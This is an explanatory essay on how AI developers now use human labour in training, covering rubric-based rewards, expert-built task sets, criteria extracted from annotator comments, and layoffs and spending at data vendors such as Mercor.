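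A panel could instead choose the rules and let a model apply them. Coyne describes a version of Constitutional AI, called Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chosen to be representative picks the principles. The model then applies the group's judgment, rather than the designers', to individual cases.

Delegation addresses the problem of scale and justifies using a model for the individual labels. It doesn't justify replacing the panel with a simulated one, because the model would only be predicting how people would vote. People would also have to check how the model applies the rules, since a principle such as "be respectful" leaves much open to interpretation.

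Coyne warns that a developer that advertises outside input but keeps control may appear to share the blame for harm while making all the important decisions itself. This is a reason not to claim public authority too readily. Under the extension view, it is at least clear who is responsible.

Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. The developer can decide style, experts can check facts, a sample of the community can judge what is offensive, and a representative body can decide politically divisive cases. Under this scheme, a model could easily take over judgments about tone, but replacing the representative body with one would be much harder to justify.

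### The jobs that people still do

According to Lambert, besides collecting preferences, developers now use human data mainly for writing prompts and for "challenging tasks at the frontier of model performance". In one example from *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA worked with data vendors to prepare research questions that each took 50 to 100 web searches to answer. Other companies' models then wrote the example solutions.

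People also write the criteria for a good answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese article, describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred workers wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

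According to the article, a computer can test whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write standards that a grader can apply.

Developers can use a small set of human labels to check the quality of a larger synthetic set, as Skywork did with its reference labels. People also settle cases that instructions don't cover. During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's researchers answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic ran a Slack channel for hard cases in its early work.

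People also still help evaluate finished models. In 2026, Apple's graders compared the company's new small model with its predecessor. A worker given the pseudonym Katya in the 凤凰网 article later graded chatbots' conversations with real users for tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

### One task in place of many comparisons

A preference label covers only two answers, but once an expert has written a task with a grader, the grader can score every answer a model later writes.

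Suppose an expert asks for an explanation of the blue sky for a child and writes a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria. One might be that the answer mentions scattered light, and another that it contains no technical terms. An LLM judge can then check each new answer against the list. For two of their task sets, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used this reward:

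reward = (c + 0.5 × a) / 1.5

Here c is the share of criteria the answer meets, and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets three of ten criteria scores 0.2, one that meets nine scores 0.6, and one that meets all ten scores 1. Meeting the last unmet criterion therefore raises the score six times as much as meeting any earlier one, which discourages the model from producing answers that are only nearly right.

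Training compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If four attempts score 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.6. The training algorithm makes the best attempt more likely and the worst one less likely, and does not adjust the middle two.

If an LLM judge scores 16 attempts at a task using an expert's rubric, the scores could rank up to 120 pairs of answers. The judge can use the same rubric to score 16 new attempts when the task comes up again, so the rubric stays useful for longer than a preference label. A survey of preference labels would attribute all these scores to the LLM judge and none to the expert who wrote the rubric.

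Developers need harder tasks as their models improve. A model learns from differences in score between its attempts at a task, so it learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Mehta and Chen dropped such groups of attempts from training. In one stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training, NVIDIA removed programming problems that its model had solved in all eight attempts, leaving only about 3,500.

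A rubric also covers only what its writer thought of. A dull explanation of the sky could meet all ten criteria, but a person comparing it with a livelier one might notice the difference immediately.

### Five task sets from one vendor

Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, a data vendor, and tested five of its expert-built task sets. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on each set, using new added weights each time, and compared each result with the original model. They used only reinforcement learning, with no example answers to imitate.

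| Task set | What each task contains | Grader | Result on one benchmark (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | A real code repository and a request for a change | Hidden tests | SWE-bench Pro V2: 86.9 → 92.1 |
| Complex constraints | A request and a rubric | GPT-6.1 Sol | MultiChallenge: 58.3 → 66.6 |
| Long tool use | A request inside a simulated company, with a rubric | GPT-6.1 Sol | AutomationBench: 14.8 → 27.5 |
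| Professional charts | A chart, a question and an expert's answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | ChartMuseum: 79.4 → 85.8 |
| Business documents | A PDF, a question and a rubric | GPT-6.1 Sol | GDP.pdf: 10.4 → 24.2 |

Across twelve benchmarks, the gains ranged from 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Surge built four of the benchmarks, including GDP.pdf, where the gain was largest. On one coding benchmark, DeepSWE, the 95 per cent interval ran from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 9.8, so the improvement there could be due to chance. On another, SWE-bench Verified, the trained model did no better than the original.

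The models seem to have learned the habits their graders rewarded. The chart model more often used code to measure a chart's marks instead of estimating them from the image. Without its tools, it gained only 0.2 points on Surge's own chart benchmark.

The rubrics for the tool-use tasks also listed things that the model must not change, and breaking any of these prohibitions reduced the reward to zero or below. After this training, the share of AutomationBench tasks on which the model broke at least one rule fell from 37.3 to 32.5 per cent. The model trained on documents also improved by 8 points on AutomationBench overall, even though it had not been trained on that kind of work. But its rubrics had no such prohibitions, and the share of tasks on which it broke a rule rose from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent. Whether an expert includes prohibitions in a rubric can evidently affect how often the model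 breaks rules.

The study is good evidence that expert-built tasks can improve an already capable model. It doesn't compare them with preference labels or with tasks written by a model, so it can't show whether they are the best use of a developer's money. The vendor also had a stake in the result.

Models did some of the checking that a developer might expect people to do. AI agents audited the GDP.pdf rubrics and judged 49 criteria to be broken. Other agents sorted the original model's failures into types, and a third agent decided when two readings of a failure differed.

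### Professional work for Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA used tasks from another vendor, AfterQuery, to train the version of Nemotron 3 Ultra that specialised in office work. NVIDIA wanted to prepare it for assignments like those in GDPval, a benchmark based on professional work. A typical assignment comes with reference files and asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a report.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the vendor AfterQuery supplied tasks for the main model to practise, and a strong model demonstrated how to do them by attempting each one several times. The main model first learned to imitate these attempts, and the next stage of training also used selected points from them. NVIDIA does not give the number or cost of the AfterQuery tasks, so their contribution can't be compared with that of its preference labels.

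### From comments to yes-or-no criteria

Developers can also extract criteria from comments that people have already written. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA did this with a part of HelpSteer3 in which annotators had explained in a few sentences what was good or bad about each answer. The dataset has 40,821 prompts with two answers each and comments from more than 7,000 people.

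For the optics lecture on the blue sky, an annotator might write that the explanation is correct but no child would understand it. The method turns this into two judgments:

- accuracy of information: yes
- suitability for children: no

The team had DeepSeek-V3 extract the criteria and quote the words in the comment that supported each one. It discarded criteria whose quotations did not match the comment and criteria that an answer met only partially. It also removed general "helpfulness" judgments because these did not identify a particular strength or fault.

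The strictest filter kept a criterion only if every other annotator of that answer had mentioned something similar, as measured by a model that compares the meanings of phrases. This cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, or 33,000 if matching criteria from different annotators are counted once.

Agreement between annotators is a reasonable test of whether an answer contains an error, but a poor test of taste. If one annotator in three finds an explanation patronising, that may be a real minority view, and filtering for agreement removes it. On Coyne's account, the method is therefore better for learning about facts than about what a population prefers.

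Three volunteers each took less than an hour to check 126 of the extracted criteria against the original comments. Their majority verdict matched DeepSeek's in 88.9 per cent of cases. The volunteers agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the remaining errors may be matters of interpretation.

The team also needed to test whether reward models could follow a stated criterion. It obtained unpublished human labels for seven specific faults, such as repetition or missing information, and reworded the faults as criteria. It kept only cases where all three annotators agreed and only one of the two answers met the criterion. The benchmark, PrincipleBench, has 487 examples, which is enough to compare reward models but far too few to train one.

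Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained on the yes-or-no criteria can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data. A developer can also choose which criterion the reward model applies, as with the one NVIDIA later built for Ultra.

### Cuts to generalists, work for specialists

News reports from 2025 describe job cuts among general raters. More than 200 contractors who rated and rewrote answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, according to a WIRED investigation summarised by Goreja (2025). Many worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. In 2023, Google had started building a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees.

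Some of the contractors feared that they had trained their own replacements. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* reports that Google was developing a model to rate answers automatically, but that it was unclear whether the model was ready to do the raters' work. Many workers instead attributed the layoffs to their complaints about pay, and two filed complaints with the US labour relations board. Google said that GlobalLogic was responsible for their working conditions. The layoffs are therefore weak evidence that automatic raters had replaced people, though Google was reportedly preparing for that.

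The change was more explicit at Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2025 it cut at least 500 people from the team that labelled data for its chatbot, Grok, and planned a tenfold increase in specialist "tutors", according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), which relied partly on Business Insider's reporting. The expansion may not have lasted. Miller reported in June 2026 that xAI had paused hiring for these jobs, but the report, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (2026), is brief and gives few details.

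The specialists come from many professions, including journalism. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features a reporter who did this work for Meta.

AI companies evidently still care whether a person does the judging. In September 2026, several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts and helped train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). The agencies involved managed more than 10,000 contractors.

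### Is spending on people falling too?

Mercor, the vendor with the best public figures, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70 per cent on a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million in six months. These figures come from a report by The Information, based on a financial document, which the Chinese site 智东西 relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

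This growth came despite the loss of a large customer. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March, and Dina (2026) also wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the breach cost Mercor Meta's business.

Mercor claims to pay 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). This is plausible because Mercor's revenue in June was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

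Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). In the company's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), claimed that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. The revenue figures fit this claim so far, but Mercor has a strong incentive to tell investors that the trend will continue.

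Some of Mercor's plans suggest that it will pay people a smaller share of its revenue. Contractors are its main cost, and it forecast that its gross margin would rise from 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030. It also bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where models can practise. According to 茄子, some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback for certain tasks.

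There is less evidence about spending across the industry. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's blog post, cites Time magazine for an estimate that each major AI company spends about $1 billion a year on human-generated data. That would be 50 to 100 times the $10–20 million that Lambert estimated for Llama 2's preference data. But the larger figure includes other kinds of human data, so the comparison doesn't show how much spending on preference labels has grown.

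A developer can spend more on human raters even as the share of labels they produce falls. One advertisement for Mercor offered at least $45 an hour for copywriting. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task costs $135 in wages, and the customer pays about $200 if wages are two-thirds of the price.

1,000 tasks × $200 = $200,000

The same money would buy 200,000 preference labels at Lambert's minimum price of about a dollar each. If a developer bought the tasks instead and used an LLM judge to grade the answers, the human share of its preference labels would be zero, even though it spent just as much on people.

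Mercor's growth suggests that AI companies are still paying people. It doesn't prove that total spending has risen, because Mercor may have taken customers from rivals such as Scale AI. Its revenue also includes evaluation work and tasks with rubrics, with no separate figure for preference labels.

The new work can pay more than general rating, but it is not secure. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat.
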